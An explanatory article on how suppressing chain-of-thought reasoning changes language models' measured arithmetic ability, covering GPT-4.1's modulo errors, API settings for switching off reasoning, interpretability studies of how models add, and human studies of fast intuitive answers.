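# Instant answers from language models, and how answer format changes measured ability

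## What does it mean to make a language model answer instantly?

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, and its user can often decide whether it writes out its reasoning before answering. Given the prompt "What is 1025 modulo 57? Answer with the number only.", a model should return a bare answer, which is a result with no reasoning written before it. Without the second sentence, most current models would first write some lines of arithmetic. Researchers call such written reasoning a chain of thought. The same model often scores very differently under the two conditions, so a test score means little unless the reader knows which condition produced it.

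Modulo is the operation that returns the remainder of a division. 57 goes into 1025 seventeen times, since 17 × 57 = 969 and 18 × 57 = 1026, so 1025 modulo 57 is 1025 − 969 = 56. This is the largest remainder that division by 57 can leave, because 57 could be subtracted again from anything larger.

### One sum, asked 56 ways

*Does 1025 modulo 57 equal 59?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the probabilities that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, gave to possible replies to this prompt. The model gave 59 a probability of 53% and 58 a probability of 46%, though neither number can be a remainder after division by 57. That leaves about 1% for all other replies, so asking repeatedly would hardly ever have produced the correct answer, 56.

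The author then ran 56 prompts of the same form, using each number from 970 to 1025, so the correct remainders ran from 1 to 56. GPT-4.1's most likely answer was usually right or off by 1 to 3. It did much better towards the low end of the range, though not on every number there. Its most likely answer mostly had a probability above 80%, so the near-even split at 1025 is unusual. A similar split appeared at 1018, where the model gave 52 a probability of 60% and 53 a probability of 40%. The correct remainder is 49, so the error is as large as the one at 1025, but it is harder to notice because 52 and 53 are possible remainders.

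GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave similar results, with a spike of wrong answers around 1000. The post charts the results for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, but gives no figures in the text. A commenter added a smaller example from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. After "15 mod 7 =", its most likely continuation is 8, and the correct answer, 1, comes second.

This evidence is informal. The author calls the post "low-effort", and the test used only one divisor, one wording and one run of consecutive numbers, so it can't be used to estimate how often GPT-4.1 fails at modular arithmetic in general. The numbers were the first ones the author tried, so they weren't selected as the worst cases. The test does show that a model can give an answer close to the right number and still break a rule that defines the operation. The author and a commenter disagreed over whether that makes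 the error alien or merely hasty.

### From the prompt to the number

Following a single reply from start to finish shows what the instruction "Answer with the number only" takes away. First, a program called a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Each token is a word or part of one, and long numbers are split too. The tokenizer for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 puts at most three digits in a token, so "1025" becomes "102" and "5", while a reply of "59" is one token.

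The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through its layers, which in a large model number in the dozens or more. At every position in the text, a layer mixes in information from earlier positions and then transforms the result, using weights that training has fixed. One run through all the layers is a forward pass. At the end of it, the model has a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

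p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The 53% for 59 and the 46% for 58 are two of these values. The software around the model then picks a token, usually at random, weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text, and starts another forward pass on the longer text.

The layers run in order, and each can use only what the layers below it have produced. Take an imaginary model with 60 layers and count each layer as one step. A forward pass then contains a chain of at most 60 dependent steps, whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand. Each layer does an enormous amount of work in parallel, but a result that emerges at layer 60 cannot go back to layer 1 within the same pass. If the answer must come next, then finding the multiple of 57, comparing it with 1025 and subtracting all have to fit into that depth, or the model has to reach the remainder by some other route. (Researchers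 have traced parts of such internal routes for simple addition.)

Writing out intermediate steps loosens this limit. Suppose the model writes "57 × 17 = 969" before it answers. One forward pass outputs the token "969" and the next takes it as input, so the model can use it just as it uses the numbers in the question, and only the subtraction remains. With L layers and T tokens of working before the answer, the longest possible chain of dependent steps grows from L to L × (T + 1). For the imaginary 60-layer model, 30 tokens of working raise it from 60 to 1,860. The model will rarely use all of these steps, since many tokens in a chain of thought are words like "so" and "then" that carry no intermediate result.

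For a language model, "instant" is a loose name for a limit on serial computation, meaning how many steps can build on one another before the answer appears. A person who gets ten more seconds can use them to check a sum. But a model's forward pass performs the same arithmetic on a busy server as on an idle one, so a bare answer that arrives after ten seconds took no more computation than one that arrives after half a second.

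A bare answer may also take more than one forward pass. GPT-4.1 writes an eight-digit product as three tokens, which takes three passes, and the later passes take the digits already written as input. A reply in JSON, such as {"answer": 56}, needs several passes to write the bracket and label before the number, although those tokens record no step of the calculation.

### Models that reason out of sight

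GPT-4.1 writes any working in the reply itself. Most leading models of late 2026 are reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually in a separate section that the user may never see. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* contrasts this with a model that answers "in a single pass", without scratch work or checking. Anthropic uses that phrase to mean the whole response, which is broader than a single forward pass.

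The same page has an example that shows well what the extra tokens buy. Asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, Claude goes through three divisions:

- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The answer is 21. Every line is a modulo sum, and each line after the first uses the remainder from the line before. A model that must reply with only the number has no written lines from which to read those remainders.

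OpenAI says these hidden sections run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. It bills for them but does not show them. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and its newer models return no thinking text unless the developer requests it.

A model's reasoning budget is the number of tokens it may use for its chain of thought. Some older models accept an explicit number, while newer ones mostly take an effort setting such as "low", "medium" or "high". Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes effort as soft guidance. At "low", Claude skips thinking on simple tasks, and at "max", it has no limit on the length of its thinking. At every level, the model determines whether to think for each request, so it can think before answering one test question and not another, even when both are sent with the same setting.

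### Ways to suppress the reasoning, and how they leak

The LessWrong post relied on an instruction in the prompt. That is enough with GPT-4.1, because any working would appear in the reply. With a reasoning model, an instruction about the form of the reply may not affect the hidden section. The model can work through the division there and then print "56", which looks the same as a bare answer. A prompt can also address the thinking directly. Anthropic suggests the sentence "Answer directly without deliberating." but warns that it does not reliably reduce thinking on Claude Haiku 5.5. Telling the model that someone is timing it is prompt framing, a statement about the situation apart from the task, and does not limit the number of forward passes.

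Developers who use a model through its API, the interface through which other programs send it requests, can often turn thinking down or switch it off. Turning it down leaves the amount of thinking uncertain. Google describes the "minimal" level of its Gemini models as equivalent to no thinking for most queries, but says the model may still reason a little on complex ones. According to Google Cloud's *Thinking*, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite return no thought content when the thinking budget is set to 0, but text that reads like reasoning may still appear in the visible output. A tester who wants only the answer therefore needs to switch thinking off and also instruct the model to give just the answer.

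A hard cap on tokens is a poor way to make a reasoning model answer instantly. Anthropic and OpenAI both count the hidden reasoning and the visible answer against the same cap, and OpenAI warns that a model can reach it before producing any visible text. It recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start out with these models. If a tester allows only a handful, the replies will be blank, and a script that marks blanks as wrong will count truncated responses as arithmetic errors. A tight cap works better for models without hidden reasoning, though a reply that opens with "To find the remainder" can still use it up before reaching a number.

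Testers can also choose an answer format meant to leave no room for steps, such as a single letter, a number field or a function call, in which the model fills in the values for a command to other software. But the model can still write its working in any field that accepts free text. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* explains that the model rejects requests that force a function call because the forced call would skip thinking, and the model would then write its working into the call's arguments and make them worse. Constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the required format, can prevent this by allowing only digits. Neither a restricted format nor constrained decoding makes the answer instant if the model has already reasoned in a hidden section.

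Forced function calls are an exception because they leave no place for a thinking section. Anthropic states that on the Claude models that accept forced calls, the response begins with the call and contains no thinking. Claude Fable 5 still accepts them and has no setting that turns thinking off, so requiring a function call can suppress thinking on that model even though no thinking setting can.

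The usage figures returned with each response are a better way to tell whether a model reasoned before answering than the response's appearance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report the number of reasoning tokens separately from the text. In one of Anthropic's sample responses, 312 of the 348 output tokens were used for thinking. A response containing only "56" is a bare answer if the reasoning count is zero, but the end of a chain of thought if the count is 312.

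### Which models still have an off switch

Developer documentation from the autumn of 2026 shows that several of the strongest models no longer let users turn reasoning off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists three models that accept the effort level "none" and two that do not. OpenAI's guide to reasoning lists two newer models that also reject it. The table shows whether users can turn reasoning off in each of the main recent models.

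| Developer | Thinking can go off | No full off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 (at high effort or below); Sonnet 5; Opus 4.8; Sonnet 5.5 through a separate setting | Claude Opus 5.5; Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra; GPT-6 Sol; GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra; GPT-6.1 Sol; GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-6.2 Sol |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Pro; 2.5 Pro; 3.8 and 3.7 Flash (lowest level "low"); 3.6 and 3.5 Flash (lowest level "minimal") |

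Claude Sonnet 5.5 is a borderline case. Developers can't turn its thinking off with the usual "disabled" value, but at high effort or below they can use another value that removes the thinking before the answer. If the request involves no tools, the response is then only text. According to Anthropic's help pages, developers can turn thinking off for Opus 5 through the API, but users of the Claude app cannot. The hosting firm Tinfoil lists Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, which are from other companies, as always reasoning.

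These restrictions also affect what a tester can measure. The LessWrong author read the probabilities of 59 and 58 directly. OpenAI now returns token probabilities for its GPT-6 models only when the effort level is "none", which excludes Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. To repeat the test on those two, a tester would have to send the same question many times and count the replies, each produced with reasoning still on.

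## How does a model compute a number without writing any steps?

Researchers have to look inside the forward pass to find out how a model reached an answer without writing any steps. Most of this research is on addition, because each sum has one right answer and even fairly small models get most short sums right. Researchers have traced parts of the calculation in several models, but they disagree about how to describe what they found.

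### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Given the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, answers 95. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two parallel paths in the forward pass that combine to produce the answer. Each path consists of features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 9.

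One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for "add something near 57" feed a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds a feature for "the sum is near 92", an estimate that is 3 too low.

The other path deals only with the last digit. Features for a number ending in 9 feed a second feature, for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which feeds a third, for "the sum ends in 5". Lindsey and colleagues call the second a lookup table feature because the model has memorised the addition table for single digits.

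Neither path could produce the answer alone. One gives an estimate of 92, which has the wrong last digit, and the other gives only the last digit, 5, which ten numbers below 100 share. Of those ten, only 95 is close to 92, since the next nearest, 85, is 7 away. The estimate can be off by up to 4 without changing the answer. A person using the school method would add 6 and 9, write 5 and carry 1 to the tens. According to Lindsey and colleagues, Claude doesn't carry a 1, although it describes the school method when someone asks how it got the answer.

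Most single neurons respond to many unrelated things, so to find these paths the researchers trained a second network, the replacement model, to imitate Claude using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They kept Claude's own attention patterns, which move information between positions in the text, and added correction terms wherever the imitation was inaccurate. For a single prompt, they could then draw an attribution graph, which shows the active features and how strongly each affects the others and the answer. They removed the weak links and grouped the remaining features by hand. To see what the arithmetic features respond to, they recorded each one's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

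An attribution graph describes the imitation, so it gives only a hypothesis about Claude itself. The researchers test such hypotheses by intervention, changing a feature inside Claude and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. They tested the "6 plus 9" feature on an academic citation. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and the feature is active when Claude predicts that year, because 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", Claude predicted 1998, which is in the same decade but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 = 18 requires. This is good evidence that the lookup feature sets the last digit, and that Claude also uses it in prompts that don't look like arithmetic.

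A second example shows that one forward pass can also hold an intermediate result. Claude completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9 by default. When other features signal that a multiplication is still to come, the 4 + 5 features also feed into later features that use the 9 to reach 27.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the successes. Even in those, they say, the method captures only a small fraction of what the model does. The graph for 36 + 59 is evidence that these two paths exist in one model, but other paths may contribute to the same answer.

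### Numbers as positions on circles

A feature such as "ends in 5" must respond to 5, 15, 25 and so on, and ignore the numbers between them. A circle is a convenient way to store this repeating pattern. On a dial with ten marks, 36 sits at mark 6, as do 6, 16 and 26. Positions repeat every ten numbers, so the dial has period 10. In general, a number a on a circle of period T sits at an angle of 360° × a/T, and two coordinates, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), record its position. Researchers call these coordinates Fourier features.

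Adding two numbers adds their angles on every circle, as the table shows for 36 and 59 after removing full turns.

| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0° | 72° | 216° | 129.6° |
| 59 | 180° | 288° | 324° | 212.4° |
| 95 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 342° |

A model needs several circles because each one separates some numbers poorly. On the circle of period 100, 95 and 96 are only 3.6° apart, so a small error can make the model confuse them. The circle of period 2 separates odd from even, so 95 and 96 are on opposite sides of it. But all odd numbers share the same point on that circle, so the model needs another, such as the circle of period 100, to distinguish 95 from 93.

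Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found these four circles in three open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models also store a number's size along a straight line, and a line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The researchers tested this description by replacing part of GPT-J's internal state with the values the helix formula predicts. For addition, this reproduced about 86% of the effect of inserting the real internal state, but only about 66% for multiplying by 1.5, so the helix misses something the model uses in that task.

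GPT-J computes a sum in stages across its 28 layers. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the two numbers to the last position in the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix position of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that position into an answer. The middle stage is the least certain. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate that calculation.

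Circles may also explain less in newer models. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's Gemma4-12B-it with thinking switched off and an instruction to return only the result. It identified a small part of the model's internal state that controls the answer, so that swapping this part between two prompts swaps their answers. Within that part, the directions that best matched the circles accounted for only 23% of this effect, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B.

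Gemma 4 writes numbers one digit at a time, so even a bare answer can be longer than one token. Juan and colleagues also took pairs of numbers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and swapped a part of the internal state that the output layer does not read when it picks the current digit. The first digit stayed the same, but in 77.6% of cases the second changed to match the other number. The model had therefore worked out the second digit, at least in part, before writing the first.

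### Rival accounts of the same sums

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, but came to a different conclusion. They argue that the models have no single procedure for arithmetic, only a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each add a little support to the answers that fit. For the prompt "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama3-8B responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. The model outputs the correct answer, 158, because it gets the most support overall.

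About 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to reproduce most of Llama3-8B's arithmetic, and the researchers matched 91% of these neurons to a rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other sums generally fell less. This is strong evidence that the rules matter, but weaker evidence against a general procedure, because the researchers chose the types of rule themselves, and a person looking for rules may find them in the parts of a larger mechanism.

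The two accounts overlap. A rule for even numbers is also a position on the circle of period 2, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the important neurons in GPT-J respond in repeating patterns with the same periods as the circles. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features exist but regard them as part of a larger mechanism. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums of two numbers below 100 right. That is too low for a procedure carried out exactly, but either a set of imperfect rules or a slightly inaccurate rotation could produce it, so accuracy doesn't show which account is right.

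An older account treats addition as symbolic work on digits, with separate circuits for each column. It is a poorer fit for the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, which read a number such as 226 as one token and so have no separate digits to line up in columns. The researchers say that models with one token per digit might work differently.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied a model of that kind, Qwen3-4B, on sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the total from left to right, so it needs to allow for the carry from columns whose digits it has not yet written. Take 123 + 392 + 136. The tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. Wen and colleagues combine these into what they call a carry potential:

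14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

The whole part of 1.51 is 1, which is the carry into the hundreds column. That column adds up to 5, so the first digit of the total is 6. The researchers propose that the model holds 1.51 as a continuous quantity with some random noise, then rounds it down. Mistakes happen when the noise pushes the quantity past a whole number.

They estimate that the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.05, which is too small to change the digit at 1.51. If the columns gave 1.98, their formula would predict about a 34% chance of the noise pushing the value past 2 and making the digit one too high. As the formula predicts, the observed error rates were highest near whole numbers and lowest about halfway between them. The formula accounts for about 80% of the variation in error rates, although the researchers estimated the noise from the same errors. When they pushed the model's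 final-layer state towards a higher or lower carry, borderline cases changed digit after a smaller push than clear ones. They have not traced the neurons that compute the carry.

The next table applies each account to 36 + 59. The last column gives the mistakes that would follow from each account, not mistakes researchers have observed on this sum.

| Account | How the model reaches 95 | Expected mistakes |
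|---|---|---|
| Bag of heuristics | Rules such as "between 90 and 100" and "ends in 5" add support, and 95 gets the most | A number that satisfies many of the rules but not all |
| Trigonometric addition | The angles add up on each circle, and only 95 fits all the resulting positions | A near neighbour, or a number with the right last digit and the wrong ten |
| Separate digits | 6 + 9 gives 5 and a carry of 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 gives 9 | One wrong column, or a dropped carry, giving 85 |
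| Noisy carry | The units column gives a carry potential of 1.5, which rounds down to 1 | Very few on this sum, since 1.5 is as far as possible from a whole number |

No single row describes both of Claude's paths. The lookup feature for last digits would fit a set of rules or a circuit for the units column, while the rough estimate of 92 is more like a position on a large circle. Since each team examined different features in different models, more than one account could be correct.

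### How Llama-3.1-8B counts months

Calendar questions are modulo questions whose answer is a name. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (May 2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and took the answer directly after the prompt. Llama adds 6 and 8 as ordinary base-10 numbers to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does not start at August and move six places round a circle, even though earlier research had shown that language models arrange the months in a circle internally.

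When the offset was no longer than one full cycle, the model got 82% of months, 92% of weekdays and 97% of hours right. Most errors came from questions where the answer wraps round to the start of the cycle, such as two months after December. The researchers also tried offsets of up to two cycles, and the table divides those results by whether the sum goes past the end of the cycle.

| Task | No wrap | Wrap |
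|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 100% | 61% |

Accuracy was lower still when the sum passed the end of the cycle twice, at 31% for months, 25% for weekdays and 18% for hours. If the model were moving round a circle, passing December would not affect its accuracy.

The most direct evidence for the hidden 14 comes from patching, which means copying part of the model's internal state from one prompt's run into another's. Copying the state for "6+8=" into a question about months should make the model answer February. Across months, weekdays and hours, such transfers gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time, and for months they worked about as often as the model answers correctly on its own. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, made the model output 14. Over 60% of such transfers from months produced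 the expected number or that number plus 100, and none produced a month. The extra 100 makes sense if the model stores sums on circles, because 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle identified.

Patching also showed that when the model got questions about months wrong, it had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. One question it got wrong asked for the month twenty months after October. October is month 10, so the sum is 30 and the answer should be June. Patching revealed the correct sum in 63% of these failures.

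The addition itself depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that part of the layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. The model uses all or some of the same neurons for the calendar tasks. Two of the 28 track odd and even, and switching off just those two moved probability from the correct answer to neighbouring answers, as the account based on circles predicts.

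Llama's skill with calendar questions did not carry over to explicit modulo questions. Feucht and colleagues asked it 1,000 questions of the form "What is (a + b) mod k?", and it did poorly for most values of k, including 7, 12 and 24, the lengths of the three cycles. It still did worse than on the calendar questions when the sums were restricted to the range those questions cover. So the final conversion seems to depend on the names of months and days, or on the way people usually ask about them. The researchers did not study how the conversion works, and they examined only one model. Their results for weekdays are also less clear, because the model seems to number the days from a different starting point.

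### What this might explain about 59

None of these researchers examined modulo errors in GPT-4.1 or Gemma-2-2B, so applying their findings to those errors is conjecture. Gemma-2-2B's answer of 8 to 15 mod 7, where 1 is correct, is the easier one to explain. Subtracting 7 from 15 once gives 8, and subtracting it again gives 1, so 8 is the right value not fully reduced. This resembles Llama computing 14 and failing to convert it to February, and the way Claude's features for 4 + 5 push towards 9 until other features signal that the calculation continues. A simpler possibility is that the model treated "mod" as a minus sign, since 15 − 7 is also 8.

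GPT-4.1 preferred 59 for 1025 mod 57, but the correct answer is 56. Failing to subtract 57 enough times cannot by itself explain this error, because the result would then be at least 113 (56 + 57). Subtracting 57 from 59 would leave 2, which is further from 56, so some earlier part of the calculation must have been inexact.

*Does 1025 modulo 57 equal 59?* points to Claude's two paths as a possible explanation, and the arithmetic gives this some support. In 36 + 59, the last digits alone determine that the answer ends in 5. In 1025 mod 57, the last digits 5 and 7 are not enough, because the remainder also depends on how many times 57 is subtracted. Subtracting it 16 times leaves 113 and subtracting it 17 times leaves 56, so the last digit changes from 3 to 6. A lookup table for pairs of last digits would therefore not help unless the model had also found the 17. The rough path could still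 produce an estimate in the high fifties, but nothing reliable would correct its last digit.

This would also explain how the answer could be larger than the divisor, since an estimate of size can go above 56. In the calendar task, the final conversion leads to one of only twelve month names, but when the answer is a number, the model can give 59 as easily as 56.

A noisy threshold would not produce 59 either. Dividing 1025 by 57 gives about 17.98, so a little noise could push the quotient past 18, but subtracting 57 eighteen times would leave −1. The model might instead have misremembered the multiple of 57 to subtract. Using 966 in place of 969 would turn 56 into 59, but it would also add 3 to every other answer in the test, and GPT-4.1 was mostly right at the low end of the range.

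An experiment could distinguish between these explanations, but it would need an open model, because outsiders cannot inspect or alter GPT-4.1's internal state. Gemma-2-2B is a convenient place to start, and the commenter who reported its error also posted an interactive attribution graph for the prompt. The first step would be to ask for many remainders with different divisors and sort the wrong answers by how far they are from the correct remainder. Unfinished reductions would be off by whole multiples of the divisor, while inexact estimates would mostly be off by a few units.

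The second step would be to patch the internal state from the modulo prompts into ordinary sums, as Feucht and colleagues did with months. If numbers such as 8 appeared at a middle layer even when the model then answered 1, that would support the idea that it computes the full sum before reducing it. For errors like 59, researchers would need to find the features for rough size and for the last digit, and replace them one at a time. If the two-path explanation is right, replacing the last-digit feature with the one for 6 should turn 59 into 56. If the model relies on a wrongly remembered multiple, correcting the answer would require changing the internal state that represents the multiple, and the same change should shift the answers for neighbouring numbers by the same amount.

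## Do people who must answer fast make the same mistakes?

GPT-4.1 gave 59 as the remainder after a division by 57, a mistake few people would make. This seems to show that language models reason differently from people, which could mean that they make different errors, respond differently when someone cuts their thinking short, or reach their answers by a different internal procedure. Evidence for one of these differences is not evidence for the others. For example, Claude and a schoolchild both answer 95 to 36 + 59 but use different methods, and two people who use the same method can make quite different mistakes.

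### The dispute over 59

In *Does 1025 modulo 57 equal 59?*, the author calls GPT-4.1's answer of 59 "alien reasoning". A person who gave that answer would seem not to understand modulo, but GPT-4.1 clearly has some method that works, because most of its answers in the test were right or nearly right. A hurried person who understood the question would more likely pick a number between 0 and 56, perhaps 20. The author worries mainly that such failures are hard to predict. People can guess which mistakes another person might make on a familiar task, and those who design tests for models rely on similar guesses. They would have little reason to look for a remainder larger than the divisor.

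A commenter replies that demanding only the number is like making a person guess at once. Most people would only notice that 57 goes into a thousand a little under 20 times, which doesn't help them find the remainder. By that standard, a method that gets within 3 of the right answer is surprisingly good, and a model with room to think would notice that 59 is impossible and correct it. The author concedes that such errors might not matter if models made them only when someone deliberately forced a quick answer, but expects that future systems will sometimes have to decide without time to think.

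The commenter is right about accuracy. A random whole number from 0 to 56 has a 7% chance of being within 3 of 56 and misses it by 28 on average. But the author is objecting to the kind of error, and a guess of 20, though much further off, is at least a possible remainder.

Neither of them asked people the question, and people might give impossible remainders too. In timed tests of the multiplication tables, adults' wrong answers tend to be correct answers to a neighbouring problem, such as 49 or 63 for 7 × 8. Suppose someone works out 17 × 57 as 570 + 350 + 49 and, in a hurry, takes 7 × 7 to be 42. They get 962 instead of 969, and subtracting that from 1025 leaves 63. A person who understands modulo could give that answer if they had no time to compare it with 57. GPT-4.1's 59 is also too large to be a remainder, but it is harder to explain because a slip to a neighbouring table entry in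 this calculation would not produce it.

People can also judge quantities roughly without counting, which psychologists call the approximate number sense. Its errors grow with the size of the quantity, so telling 100 dots from 200 is about as easy as telling 10 from 20. It can help someone estimate that 36 + 59 is a bit under 100, but it doesn't help with remainders, because 1025 and 1026 are almost the same size but leave remainders of 56 and 0 when divided by 57. GPT-4.1's near misses therefore suggest an ability with no obvious human counterpart.

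*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) points to another possible difference between people and models. If a model stores a number digit by digit, one wrong digit could move the answer by 10 or 100, and a rough sense of size doesn't produce errors like that. However, GPT-4.1's small errors don't fit the pattern of wrong digits particularly well.

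### What people answer under a deadline

Dual-process theory, the usual explanation for the mistakes people make in haste, distinguishes fast, automatic intuition (System 1) from slow, effortful deliberation (System 2). In its best-known version, intuition first supplies a tempting answer, which deliberation may then correct. People with no time to deliberate should therefore give the tempting answer, and correct answers to trick questions should mostly come after deliberation.

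The psychologist Valerie Thompson and her colleagues helped develop the two-response method to test this. Participants give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they like to give a final answer. Thompson's participants rarely changed their answers, but some may have deliberated before giving the first one.

Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, tried to prevent people from deliberating before their first answer in four experiments. One only told people to answer quickly. Another gave them 3 seconds, which is about how long a separate group took just to read the problem and click on an option. A third had them remember a pattern of four dots while answering, which used up the working memory that deliberation needs. The remaining experiment combined the deadline with the dots.

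The participants solved two kinds of problem. In a base-rate problem, they might read about an event with 995 IT technicians and 5 boxers, then judge whether a "strong" person there is more likely to be a technician or a boxer. The description suggests a boxer, but the numbers favour a technician. In the other kind, they judged whether a conclusion followed logically from two statements. "Roses are flowers" does not follow from "All flowers need water" and "Roses need water", even though it is true. The table shows the results for problems whose tempting answer was wrong, averaged over the four experiments.

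| First answer, then final answer | Base-rate problems | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right, then right | 30% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Most people who first gave the tempting answer kept it, as dual-process theory predicts. But when the final answer was right, the first answer had usually been right too (74.8% of the time for base-rate problems and 87.6% for logic problems). Neither the deadline nor the memory task made people less likely to be right both times. Extra time changed whether the answer was right in only about one in eight base-rate cases and one in ten logic cases.

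Each problem had only two options, so people who guessed at random would be right half the time. Bago and De Neys reply that on control problems, where the tempting answer was also correct, people were right both times in about 90% of base-rate trials and 73% of logic trials, rates that random clicking could not produce. Showing that nobody deliberated is harder. In the deadline-only experiment, the researchers discarded the 12% of trials in which participants missed the 3-second deadline, but a quick thinker could still have reasoned a little in the rest. Some psychologists remain unconvinced that most correct answers are intuitive.

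*Single-Heuristic Reasoning* describes earlier experiments in which time pressure and mental load only slightly reduced the number of analytical answers. In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, De Neys argues that theorists were wrong to assume that people can reach some answers only by deliberating. On this view, a person's fast answer depends heavily on what they have learned to do without effort, and the same could be true of a model.

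People under time pressure also make highly predictable mistakes when a question suggests a wrong answer. In the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, gave 62 people 50 versions of this problem. One version described a building with 340 dogs and cats in total and 300 more dogs than cats, and asked how many cats there were. The tempting answer is 40, and the correct one is 20. Participants had 5 seconds to give a first answer while remembering a pattern, then unlimited time to give a final one.

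Of the 62, 38 were mostly wrong from start to finish, even after deliberating. About 95% of the wrong first answers were the tempting one, on both the first problem and the last. The participants chose from four options, which limited the wrong answers they could give, but *Slower is not always better* reports a similar pattern, with 259 tempting wrong answers to the bat-and-ball problem and 15 of any other kind. A tester who knows the problem can therefore predict nearly every human error, whereas GPT-4.1's errors in the 59 post could not be predicted this way.

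### The bat colony test

The bat-and-ball problem belongs to the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of questions that the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005. Each question has an answer that comes to mind easily but is wrong. For *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski wrote 150 new questions that follow the same patterns and gave them to people and to ten OpenAI models.

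One question describes a colony of bats that doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and asks how long the colony takes to fill half the cave. The answer is 59 days, because the colony doubles on the last day. The researchers classed 59 as correct, 30 (half of 60) as intuitive, and any other answer as atypical. GPT-3-babbage, a small early model, gave an atypical answer, "about 10 days".

The table gives results for people and for several models. For most rows, the atypical share is what remains after subtracting the other two.

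| Who answered | Correct | Intuitive | Atypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003, prompted to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| ChatGPT-4, prompted for the shortest answer | 88% | 10% | 2% |

The smallest models mostly gave atypical answers, often because they failed to understand the question. The larger GPT-3 models understood enough to give the tempting wrong answer, and gave it more often than people did. That answer made up 84% of GPT-3-davinci-003's errors, close to the 89% for people. The ChatGPT models, which usually wrote out their reasoning without being asked to, were right much more often.

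Adding "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to the prompt made GPT-3-davinci-003 write out its reasoning every time. It got more questions right, but its errors looked less human, because it often planned or carried out the algebra badly and gave a number that people would be unlikely to guess. Only 40% of its wrong answers were now the tempting one. When Hagendorff and colleagues instead told ChatGPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer without explaining, its score fell to 88%, from 95% in a comparison run. It gave the tempting wrong answer to 10% of the questions and other wrong answers to 2%. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly.

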